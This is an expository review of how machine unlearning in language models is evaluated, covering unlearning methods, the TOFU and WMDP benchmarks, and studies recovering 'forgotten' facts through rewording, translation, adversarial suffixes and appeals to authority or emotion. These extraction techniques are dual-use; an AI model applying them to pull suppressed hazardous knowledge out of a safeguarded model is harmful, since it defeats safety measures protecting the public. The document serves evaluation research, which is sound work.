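# Recovering unlearned knowledge from language models by persuasive prompts and conversation

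## What unlearning does to a model and how forgetting is usually tested

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a chosen part of its training data. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that part might be one person's private details, a series of novels, or hazardous technical knowledge. Researchers mostly test whether unlearning worked by asking the altered model about the chosen material and counting its correct answers.

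A low count can overstate how much a model has forgotten. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) found that knowledge that seemed forgotten on such a test often came back when a user told the model its answer was wrong or talked with it before asking. Evaluators usually try only the direct question, so in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) asked unlearned models the same questions with appeals to authority, logic or emotion added.

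A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Given some text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating. Training adjusts the weights to make the text in the training data more probable. The model stores what it has learned about Draco Malfoy in the same weights as its grammar, so there is no separate entry for him that an engineer could look up and delete.

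### Why developers unlearn instead of retraining

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons for unlearning. Privacy laws in Europe and California let people demand that their data be erased, models can reproduce passages from copyrighted books, and an assistant that knows enough biology might help someone build a weapon. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives a privacy example, a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them.

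The clean way to remove material from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this takes too much computing time to be practical. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that Meta's Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards, took more than 184,000 hours of GPU time to train, while the paper's unlearning method took about one hour.

A developer could also train the model to refuse certain questions, but people find ways around refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) that an unlearned model is inherently safer because even a successful attacker would find nothing to extract. This is true only if unlearning has actually removed the knowledge.

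### The forget set, the retain set and the ideal result

Call the full training data $D$. The forget set $D_f$ is the part the model should lose, and the retain set $D_r$ is the rest, on which the model should stay as it was. Pan and Wang define the target as the model one would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone:

$$\theta_r = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, D \setminus D_f)$$

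Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ is the original training loss, which falls as the model predicts its training text better. The model with weights $\theta_r$ is the retrained reference. Unlearning succeeds when the altered model behaves like this reference on the forget set and performs like the original on everything else.

A model can meet this ideal and still answer questions about what it has forgotten. Someone who has never opened a Harry Potter book can complete "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with two plausible names, and so could a retrained reference model. A model that produces gibberish or answers "I don't know" to everything does not meet the ideal.

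Nobody can run every unlearning step against all of a model's remaining training data, so the retain set is often a sample of that data or a general corpus such as Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

### Five methods

The "Who's Harry Potter" method, or WHP, replaces specific continuations with generic ones. Eldan and Russinovich asked, for every token in the books, what a model that had never read them would have predicted. They approximated the answer in two ways and combined them. First they trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it leaned even harder toward Hogwarts and Hermione. Then they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 telling names and phrases with bland substitutes ("Quidditch" became "Skyball", "Harry" became "Jon") and ran the original model on the translated text. The generic prediction is

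$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each $v$ is a list of raw scores, one per possible next token, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The formula takes the original model's scores on the translated text and, for each token whose score rose with the extra training on the books, subtracts $\alpha$ times the rise ($\alpha$ was 5). The token that then has the highest score becomes the new training label. About 150 training steps on the original text with these labels were enough. Afterwards the model completed the sentence about Harry's best friends with "a talking cat and a dragon".

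Gradient ascent, GA, is cruder. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text; GA raises it on the forget set. Written as a quantity to minimise, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. Each step makes the true answer less likely. Eldan and Russinovich tried this idea and gave it up. Penalising "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" mostly damages the model's grasp of introductions, and once "Ron" has become unlikely as the name of a best friend, "Hermione" takes first place.

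The objective also has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability can decrease without limit. Zhang and colleagues showed that the training updates stay at about full strength even on answers the model has already stopped giving, and that the model's general ability then breaks down, which they call catastrophic collapse.

GA+KL adds a brake:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA+KL}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

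The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match; $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning. Each step lowers the probability of the forget-set answers and penalizes any drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the retain set. This penalty can fail to keep the model coherent. Maini and colleagues asked a model about an invented author's career after two passes of this training over the forget set, and its reply trailed off into "running running running".

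Negative preference optimization, NPO, borrows from the training that teaches chatbots which of two replies people prefer. Zhang and colleagues kept only the rejected half of each pair and put the forget-set answers there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

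What counts is the answer's probability relative to its old value, with $\beta$ setting how quickly the pressure eases. The gradient, the direction and size of each weight change, equals GA's multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1, so NPO begins as plain gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ falls to about 0.18 once the answer's probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

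Representation misdirection for unlearning, RMU, leaves the answer out of its objective altogether. As text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU works on these. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the objective, with the weighting factor written here as $\lambda$, as

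$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\|M_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\|M_\theta(t)-M_{\text{ref}}(t)\|^2\Big]$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at a chosen layer for token $t$, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same activation in the original model, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is random but fixed, and $c$ sets its length. The first term pushes activations on forget-set text toward this vector, and the second keeps activations on retain-set text close to their original values. Later layers then receive noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up, so the model answers incorrectly. Later papers credit RMU to Li and colleagues. Another version of their paper presents a closely related method called CUT, which steers activations toward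 those of a novice in the subject instead of toward a random vector.

WHP, GA, GA+KL and NPO measure their loss on the model's output probabilities, while RMU measures it on hidden activations. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also draws this contrast between NPO and RMU. But all five methods change the weights, and an output-based loss can also disturb a model's internals considerably.

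### The benchmarks

To test whether a model had forgotten Harry Potter, Eldan and Russinovich built 300 prompts from passages of the books, designed to draw out knowledge of the story. GPT-4 sorted the completions by how much familiarity with the books they showed. The resulting score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 over 120 training steps, but the two researchers did not fully trust GPT-4's sorting, so they also read the final model's completions themselves. They found leaks, such as the model naming Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, though it attributed the school to a nonexistent "Harry Hex" series. Shah and colleagues reuse the 300 prompts and add 300 about United States senators who served between 2000 and 2010.

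Nobody knows everywhere a famous book is discussed in a model's training data. TOFU avoids this problem with invented authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 create 200 of them, with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, trained models on all 4,000 pairs, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The invented lives appear nowhere else, so a model trained only on the remaining authors is a good retrained reference and takes little compute to make. None of the four methods they tried matched that reference without severely damaging the model. Zhang and colleagues later reported that NPO, combined with ordinary training on the retain set, passed the statistical comparison with the reference even for 20 authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the field's de facto testbed.

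The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security with multiple-choice questions. The questions cover material adjacent to the dangerous knowledge, with anything sensitive removed. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. The evaluator counts the letter the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The biology part, which most of the later evidence uses, has 1,273 questions. The forget set consists of scientific papers and other documents, not the test questions, so the forgetting has to carry over from the documents to the questions.

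MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in school, university and professional subjects, tests general ability. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still reports WMDP accuracy to measure forgetting and MMLU accuracy to measure remaining general ability.

Pan and Wang's direct-question results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, after unlearning the biology material show why the second number matters.

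| Model | WMDP biology, % correct | MMLU, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.32 | 57.36 |
| GA | 25.06 | 24.81 |
| GA+KL | 26.47 | 26.88 |
| NPO | 25.29 | 27.70 |
| RMU | 27.18 | 55.22 |

All four methods give similarly low biology scores (first column), but the GA, GA+KL and NPO models also score near chance on MMLU, so their low biology scores may show only that they can no longer handle multiple-choice questions. A model that answered B every time would also score about 25%. Only the RMU model kept most of its general ability, and even then the MMLU average can hide damage to particular subjects. Li and colleagues found that CUT left performance on college biology largely intact but sharply reduced it on virology.

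### One wording, one turn, one answer

An evaluation of this sort is one-shot. The evaluator asks for each fact once and scores what comes back.

TOFU and WMDP each ask a question in only one way. In TOFU, the unlearning procedure trains against that same wording, since the forget set consists of the test's own questions and answers. Maini and colleagues, who created TOFU, recognized that an algorithm might change the model's output only in the neighbourhood of a particular query and so create "a false promise of unlearning". WMDP is better in this respect because unlearning never uses its questions, but the evaluator still puts each question in a single standard format.

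These tests also usually consist of a single turn, with no conversation before the question and no follow-up after the answer. In ordinary use, people object to a chatbot's answers, ask again, and return to subjects from earlier in the conversation.

The usual tests also score only one answer to each question. WMDP takes the top-scoring letter, and TOFU's comparison with the true answer uses greedy output, in which the model writes the most probable token at every step. The evaluator doesn't see the runner-up, which can matter a great deal. Eldan and Russinovich tracked the next token after "Harry Potter studies" as unlearning went on. The original model gave "magic" a probability of 0.22, the highest of any token. After 40 steps "the" had overtaken it, so greedy output would already have made the unlearning look successful, even though "magic" still had a probability of 0.18. That probability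 took 120 steps to reach zero.

Some standard measures include the probabilities of answers other than the model's top one. Eldan and Russinovich added up the probability of all the telltale next tokens on 30 prompts, and it fell from 0.244 to 0.006 after unlearning. TOFU's truth ratio divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a reworded true one, adjusting for length. If a model writes "Romance" but still gives "Historical Fiction" a higher probability than the typical false answer, the ratio shows it. These measures relax only the last restriction. They still use one wording of each question, with no conversation before it.

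### Suppressing an answer and removing the knowledge

Suppose someone asks an unlearned model which house Draco Malfoy belonged to, and it answers Ravenclaw instead of Slytherin. Training may have removed the link between Malfoy and Slytherin from the weights, in which case the model is guessing, much as a retrained reference would. Or training may have only suppressed the link, leaving it in the weights but making "Slytherin" an unlikely reply to that question in that form. The evaluator marks the answer wrong in either case. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because suppressed facts and missing facts produce the same score.

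The training objectives give some reason to expect that unlearning suppresses knowledge rather than erasing it. GA and NPO reward a low probability for particular strings of text after particular prompts, and NPO's pressure fades once that probability is low, regardless of what else the weights still contain. RMU's forgetting target is met when activations at one layer look random on forget-set text, and its formula doesn't require other layers to lose information. This doesn't prove that the knowledge survives, but it means a model can meet its training target while the knowledge is still in place.

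Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick the correct WMDP option from the activations of models unlearned with CUT. It did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which is stronger evidence of removal than a low test score. But the probe can only detect what a linear classifier can read from the activations a plain question produces. It would miss a fact that becomes active only when the question is asked in another form.

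*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, recovered lost material by training unlearned models a little further on loosely related text, and concluded that current methods "simply suppress the model outputs". But further training changes the weights, so the new training may have supplied some of the recovered material.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. So if a reworded question or a preceding conversation raises the number of correct answers, and neither lucky guesses nor clues in the prompt explain the rise, the model still contained facts that the direct question failed to elicit. If none of the evaluator's prompts elicit the facts, the model may have lost them, or the evaluator may not have found the right prompt yet.

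## Setting a baseline before the test

If a model answers "Slytherin" only after someone rewords the question, it may have retained the answer despite unlearning. It may also have guessed, inferred the answer from general knowledge, or picked it up from the new wording. Before counting the answer as recovered knowledge, an evaluator has to estimate how many correct answers these other causes would produce on their own.

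### Guesses, inferences and clues

Hogwarts has four houses, so a model that has lost all its knowledge of Draco Malfoy except that he went to Hogwarts still has a one in four chance of guessing his house. If the evaluator tries three wordings and counts the fact as recovered when any of them works, a model that guesses independently each time succeeds with probability $1-(3/4)^3$, about 58%. Telling the model that its first answer was wrong also raises its chance of guessing correctly, because only three houses remain.

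Inference is harder to spot. A model that has unlearned an invented senator from Utah may decline to answer when the evaluator simply asks for his party. If the evaluator tells it to reason step by step, it may answer "Republican" because Utah usually elects Republicans. The answer is correct even though the model has retained no information about him.

The prompt can also contain the answer, or most of it. An obvious case is "Draco walked back to the Slytherin common room; which house was he in?" A subtler one comes from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested unlearned models on TOFU's invented authors. In its featured example of recovery, a model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" after a prompt that stressed academic research. The surname makes Kuwait City the natural guess. The direct question contains the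 same surname, so the new wording added no clue, but it may have made the model more likely to use the surname.

Across eight styles of prompt, Gupta and colleagues counted between 72.8% and 84.3% of answers as leaks, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% for the original model. The original model's score is a rough upper limit, but it doesn't show how many of those answers a model never trained on text about the authors would also have given. A second language model wrote the prompts and reworked the ones that failed, so the tested model also had more than one chance to guess correctly.

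Another worry is that a prompt found by automated search could itself contain the answers it seems to recover from the model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this for Enhanced GCG, a procedure that searches for a 100-token string which, placed before any question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Earlier work had used such a string to reach nearly 55% on the biology part of WMDP. Picking one of four options takes two bits, so specifying the correct answers to 55% of about 1300 questions takes about $1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430$ bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold $100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500$ bits, which is in principle enough to contain those answers.

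A string with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them, especially as the earlier search had used fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues therefore overtrained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions, searched for a string using that copy and seven of the questions, and then gave the string to the ordinary model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This model had not undergone unlearning, so the string was not releasing suppressed knowledge. It may have supplied answers, as they conclude, or it may have made the model better at choosing letters. Another of their results leaves the second possibility open. With an Enhanced GCG string, accuracy was 53.9% when they scored the model's preferred letter but 26.3% when they scored what it wrote in its own words.

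They advise testers to put as little information as possible into the test and to report how much they add. Putting the same sentence before every question easily meets this standard if its writer hasn't seen the answers. Prompts tailored to each question need closer checking.

### Subtracting the reference's gain

Inspecting prompts for clues only goes so far, since nobody can list everything a model might infer. A retrained reference takes care of this without a list, because whatever it gets right about the forget set comes from guessing, inference or clues. The evaluator puts every prompt to both models and computes

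$$\text{recovery} = (U_{\text{changed}} - U_{\text{direct}}) - (R_{\text{changed}} - R_{\text{direct}})$$

where $U$ is the unlearned model's percentage of correct answers and $R$ the reference's. The numbers below are invented, for a test of 200 questions.

| | Direct question | Changed prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 20% | 46% | 26 points |
| Retrained reference | 22% | 35% | 13 points |

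The unlearned model gains 26 points, but a model with nothing to recover gains 13, which leaves 13 points of recovery. Subtracting this baseline also removes some scoring errors, because a lenient scorer will be lenient with both models.

The 13-point estimate has a standard error of about 6 points if the four percentages are treated as independent, so it is only about two standard errors above zero. With 40 questions, the number Gupta and colleagues used, the standard error would be about 14 points.

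The formula can also mislead when unlearning has pushed a model below the reference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the unlearned model scores 6% on the direct question and 22% with the changed prompt, while the reference scores 22% both times. The formula gives 16 points of recovery, yet the unlearned model now only matches the score of a model that never saw the material. So the evaluator should also compare the two models under the changed prompt alone. That difference is zero in this example. In the table it is 46 minus 35, or 11 points, close to the 13 from the formula.

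Researchers working on image models already compare unlearned models with retrained ones. *UNO* (2025) compares how much an unlearned image generator and a retrained one change after the same short training on forgotten images. For image classifiers, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, look for slightly altered forget-set images that the unlearned model still recognizes and the retrained model doesn't. They call this residual knowledge and found it in over 7% of forget-set images on one standard dataset. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that two models that are statistically alike on the original images will still disagree on some altered ones. A test for residual knowledge should therefore check whether the unlearned model is right more often than the retrained one, not just whether the two disagree.

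### The comparison on image-and-text models

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) ran a version of this test on models that answer multiple-choice questions about images in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*. They trained each original model on 1,000 questions, picked 100 to forget, and trained a reference model in the same way on the other 900. Both models start from the same pre-trained model and adjust only a small set of added weights, so the reference was not trained from scratch. They produced 234 unlearned models using six unlearning methods at three learning rates, across several models and two question sets.

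The reference models answered 77–85% of the forget questions correctly without having trained on them. If the test had expected a model to score 25% after successful unlearning, all of them would have failed.

For the recovery test, Khan and colleagues kept each question and image but put the answer options in three new orders: shifted by one place, shifted by two, and reversed. They counted a question as recovered if the model missed it in the original order and got it right in all three new ones. With four options, a model guessing at random would get all three right only once in 64 tries, so this definition rules out most lucky guesses. The model could still reach the right answers by inference, which the reference is meant to measure.

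| Model and question set | Unlearned, % of missed questions recovered | Retrained, % | Questions behind the retrained figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MMBench | 13 | 26 | 5 of 19 |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 23 | 17 | 4 of 23 |
| BakLLaVA, MMBench | 16 | 10 | 2 of 20 |
| BakLLaVA, ScienceQA | 26 | 26 | 6 of 23 |
| Qwen, MMBench | 4 | 0 | 0 of 18 |
| LLaVA with shuffled training, MMBench | 9 | 7 | 1 of 15 |
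| LLaVA with shuffled training, ScienceQA | 25 | 6 | 1 of 18 |

The last column is calculated from the accuracies Khan and colleagues report. In the first five rows, the unlearned models recovered questions about as often as reference models with no hidden knowledge, so Khan and colleagues saw no sign of hidden knowledge. Without the references, 23% or 26% would have looked like a leak. But each retrained figure is based on six questions or fewer, and a test this small would miss a modest amount of surviving knowledge.

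There may also have been little knowledge to recover. Before unlearning, the LLaVA and BakLLaVA models scored 18 to 21 points higher than their reference models on the forget questions. Reordering the answer options cut that lead to between 5 and 11 points. Much of what these models had learned was which letter went with which question, and a test that reorders the options cannot recover that.

So Khan and colleagues retrained LLaVA on four option orders of every question, which made it learn the content. It then kept a 14-point lead over the reference even on an order it had never seen. After unlearning, the models again barely differed from the reference on MMBench, but on ScienceQA they recovered 25% of the questions they had missed, compared with 6% for the reference.

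This is their best evidence of suppressed knowledge, but it has two weaknesses. The 6% is one question out of 18. If the reference's true rate were also 25%, it would recover one question or none about 4% of the time, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The two percentages also cover different questions. A heavily unlearned model misses easy questions that the reference can answer by inference, and it will recover some of those by inference too. Counting only questions the reference misses would remove this problem.

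Their definition is also unclear. The text describes answers that were right in every rotated and reversed order, but a note to the results mentions only the reversed order for these models. If only the reversed order counted, random guessing among four options would produce 25%.

Some of their other checks should be run before any recovery test. MMBench contains 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, and a random split leaves copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set. A reference model trained on that retain set is therefore trained on material it is supposed to lack. They also tested their scorers with wrong answers. One lenient scorer, used without the options in the prompt, gave an untrained model 0.87 for the correct letters and 0.84 for incorrect ones, so it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

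### When there is no retrained model

Retraining a modern language model is usually too expensive, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) confirms, so evaluators need a substitute for the retrained reference model.

An evaluator can invent the facts, as TOFU does, and then make the reference model by repeating only a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning. But a model may store facts from fine-tuning differently from facts that appeared throughout its original training.

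Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested this by pairing real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with made-up ones. They applied NPO with identical settings to two image-and-text models. Performance fell sharply on the fine-tuned facts within the first pass over the data, but much more slowly on the pre-trained facts. The gap was smaller when they averaged over eight unlearning methods, partly because some methods forgot almost nothing and others wrecked the model.

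They also offer a theoretical reason. Fine-tuned facts have a perfect undo, since going back to the weights from before fine-tuning removes them at no cost to anything the model knew then. Pre-trained facts have no such earlier version to return to. For those, Chew and colleagues derive a minimum loss of other knowledge:

$$\text{loss} \ge \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0$$

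Here $\gamma$ is how far the score on the target facts must fall, and $K$ is the most that score can change per unit of movement in the weights, so the weights must move at least $\gamma/K$. The constant $\mu$ sets how steeply other knowledge deteriorates with distance, and $\varepsilon_0$ limits how much a small move could improve it. The result depends on that deterioration growing with the square of the distance, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption. Its measurements are still consistent with the result, and a method that cleanly removes knowledge of invented authors may do worse at removing knowledge of Harry Potter.

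An evaluator can also use a model released before the facts existed as a baseline. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, came out before TOFU, so it cannot have learned about TOFU's fictional authors. Its score under each prompt gives some idea of how well a model can do by guessing and inference.

Such a model also hasn't been trained on the retain set, which affects the baseline. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 and 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU authors, and its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions that they describe as concerning different people. The questions apparently share patterns that help a model answer about people who weren't in its training data. A retrained reference would have learned those patterns from the retain set, so an untrained Phi-1.5 sets the baseline too low and makes recovery look larger. Any older model may also differ in size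 and in how well it follows instructions, and either difference could change how it responds to a reworded question.

### Passing one benchmark

Even a good reference model supports a conclusion only about the prompts both models received. Lizzo and Heck (2026) base their argument in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* on this limit. A model shows "behavioral forgetting" when it appears to have forgotten on a particular test. Privacy requires the information to be inaccessible, and the same fact can be reached in many ways, including through paraphrases, translations, other scripts and deliberate attacks. Lizzo and Heck recommend that benchmarks test the original questions first, then rewordings that keep the meaning, then attacks. They answer the objection that broad testing is expensive by saying that a narrow test is fine as long as the claim is equally narrow.

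Their evidence comes from their own *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which translates TOFU into several languages. They trained models to forget facts about 20 fictional authors in one language, then used TOFU's statistical test to compare them, in that language and the others, with a reference model trained only on the data to be retained. A model passes when $p$ is above 0.1, which means the test shows no clear difference from the reference. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English (0.257), Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi's own script (0.040). After unlearning in Hindi, it passed in Hindi (0.154) but failed in English (0.002). Bilingual reviewers approved at least 93% of the translations they sampled in each language, so bad translation is unlikely to explain the pattern.

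These results show that a pass in one language doesn't guarantee a pass in another. They are weaker evidence that anyone could recover the facts, because the test detects any difference from the reference, including damage. In the same experiments, gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's general ability to zero, and the damaged model failed the English test by a wider margin than the original model, which still knew all the authors. Llama 3's ability score in Hindi script also fell from 0.41 to 0.28 after unlearning in English, so damage could explain part of its failure there too. To separate damage from surviving knowledge, an evaluator would have to ask both models the questions in Hindi and count the correct answers.

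## Asking with appeals to authority, reasoning and emotion

Unlike translation, persuasive framing keeps a question in its original language. It asks for the same fact but adds a reason to answer, such as the asker's official position or how badly they want to know. People have used such appeals to get chatbots to break their safety rules. Shah and colleagues tested whether the appeals also recover facts that a model has unlearned.

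Shah and Le published the first version of their study in October 2025. It covered only Harry Potter and only the WHP method, and it was mostly about persuasion. Appeals to authority averaged 25.4% factual recall, while emotional appeals averaged 3.1%. The 2026 revision, with Hu as a third author, adds the United States senators, GA+KL and an experiment with rewritten prompts. It also shifts the emphasis from a prompt's persuasive framing to the names it mentions.

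The revision is more reliable, partly because the first version contradicts itself. The first version's text reports that, for Llama-2-7B, one correlation between a prompt's names and the model's recall fell from 0.837 to −0.017 after unlearning, but a table in the same version shows it rising from −0.017 to 0.837.

### Four wordings of one question

Most of Eldan and Russinovich's 300 Harry Potter prompts are sentences to complete. Shah and colleagues wrote 300 prompts about senators by hand in the same style. GPT-4 then turned each base prompt into three persuasive variants, for a total of 1,200 prompts per subject, including the originals. A question about Draco Malfoy illustrates the four wordings.

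| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | What house was Draco Malfoy in? |
| Emotional | It would mean the world to me if you could tell me what house Draco Malfoy was in. |
| Logical | Given the Malfoy family history, which house was Draco Malfoy in? |
| Authority | As a Hogwarts records official, can you confirm which house Draco Malfoy was in? |

Shah and colleagues print the three variants only as far as "house", and the remaining words repeat the direct question. All four prompts ask for the same fact but give the model different information. The logical wording suggests that the house runs in the family, which could help a model that has lost the link to Slytherin but still associates the Malfoys with a certain kind of wizard. The authority wording mentions Hogwarts. The researchers rated 50 variants of each kind for whether the intended appeal was clearly present and regenerated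 the ones that failed, but this check wouldn't catch an added hint.

They tested four models from Meta, all small by current standards: OPT-2.7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B (the last number is the model's weights in billions). For Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter, they used the WHP model that Eldan and Russinovich released. They did the unlearning for the others themselves, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) 100 times that of the original WHP work, so these models may not behave like the original.

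The next table gives the effect of unlearning on the direct question, as the drop in factual recall in percentage points.

| Model | Harry Potter, WHP | Harry Potter, GA+KL | Senators, WHP | Senators, GA+KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 27 | 34 | 30 | 34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22 | 37 | 29 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 42 | 8 | 32 |
| Llama-2-13B | 18 | 41 | 5 | 27 |

The models kept 93% to 95% of their original general ability, so unlearning hadn't simply broken them. But WHP barely changed the two largest models' answers about senators, so when one of them answers a persuasive prompt correctly, there was little forgotten knowledge to recover.

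### What the judges counted as factual

Each model wrote one answer per prompt, up to 300 tokens long, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities. Three small OpenAI models then judged the answers, and a fourth broke ties, so every result in the study depends on how they judged.

Shah and colleagues define factual recall as content that correctly reproduces information from the unlearned subject. The instruction they print for the judges doesn't match this definition. Under it, the judge goes through a response sentence by sentence and estimates what percentage is factual ("objectively verifiable"), what percentage is subjective or unverifiable, and what percentage is fabricated or false. The judge receives only the response, without the question, the correct answer, or any statement that the subject is Harry Potter.

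If a model is asked which house Draco belongs to, it could reply that Hogwarts is a school in a series of novels by J. K. Rowling. Everything in that reply is verifiable, so it could score 100% without answering the question. A reply that repeats true statements from the prompt could also score well.

Judges following the instruction can also mark down a correct answer. If the model replies that it understands how much this means to the user, that it's happy to help, and that Draco was in Slytherin, only one sentence in three is verifiable, so the reply would score lower than the single word "Slytherin", which would get full marks. Emotional appeals probably invite such sympathetic padding, which might account for part of their 3.1% in the first version, if its judges used the same instruction.

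When Eldan and Russinovich scored completions of the same 300 prompts, they gave GPT-4 both the prompt and the completion and told it to list only references that appeared in the completion and not in the prompt, so that repeating the prompt would not raise the score. They also had it give a separate grade to completions that seemed to be lucky guesses, which added nothing to the score.

Shah and colleagues report that their three judges agreed on the top two categories in 98% of cases. This result is weaker than it sounds, because three categories allow only three possible pairs and the tie-breaker was apparently used only when all three judges picked different pairs. Judges choosing pairs at random would avoid the tie-breaker 78% of the time. Two judges can also pick the same pair but disagree about whether the response is mostly factual or mostly invented.

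Even if the judges agreed closely, they could still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that the scores of two small open models correlated better with each other than with human scores, where the correlations were only 0.28 and 0.34. Both models were also too generous. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the best model judge came slightly closer to the human reference than another human did on task quality, an objective criterion, but every model judge fell well short on two subjective criteria.

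Whether Malfoy was in Slytherin is a matter of fact, so a judge given the correct answer would probably do well. The researchers adjusted the judges' rubric using four human validators' labels for some of the responses. This may have improved the judging on average, but a judge that hasn't seen the question still can't tell whether a response answers it.

### What authority adds

The results for Llama-3.1-8B on Harry Potter show a clear rise in factual recall under both unlearning methods.

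| Method | Direct | Authority | Point gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | 25.3% | 37.0% | 11.7 | 46% |
| GA+KL | 16.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 | 106% |

The point gain is the difference between the two percentages, and the relative gain is that difference divided by the direct recall. GA+KL has a much larger relative gain partly because its direct recall is lower. With authority wording, the two models are only four points apart, although GA+KL appeared to have unlearned considerably more when asked directly.

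With 300 prompts in each wording, the standard error of these differences is at most about 4 points if the two sets of answers are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain either gain. But these two rows don't represent the whole study. In some other combinations of subject, model and method, appeals to authority did no better than the direct question. The first version's relative gains also varied widely, from 128% for the smallest model to 15% for the largest.

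The model's recall before unlearning is also uncertain. According to the earlier table, WHP lowered its direct recall by 19 points and GA+KL lowered it by 42. Adding these drops back gives an original recall of about 44% for WHP and 58% for GA+KL, though both methods started from the same model. At least one of the four figures must come from a different measurement.

Shah and colleagues did not test a model retrained without the knowledge, so nobody can subtract the gain such a model would have made. They ran the original models on all four wordings, but those models know the answers, so they can't show this gain. The judges called more answers factual, by 11.7 and 17.0 points, and recovered knowledge may account for all, some or none of these gains.

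### Spreading activation and the entanglement score

The revision explains these gains with an idea from psychology. In the 1980s John Anderson described human memory as a network of linked concepts, in which thinking of one concept activates its neighbours, which activate theirs. A memory with many links is easier to recall because activation reaches it from several directions. Shah and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in a language model, so a prompt that mentions several well-connected characters may recover a fact that a prompt mentioning fewer doesn't.

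If an unlearning method suppresses answers but leaves the links in place, prompts that involve more of the network should still produce more correct answers afterwards. This pattern should not hold if the method damages the stored knowledge itself.

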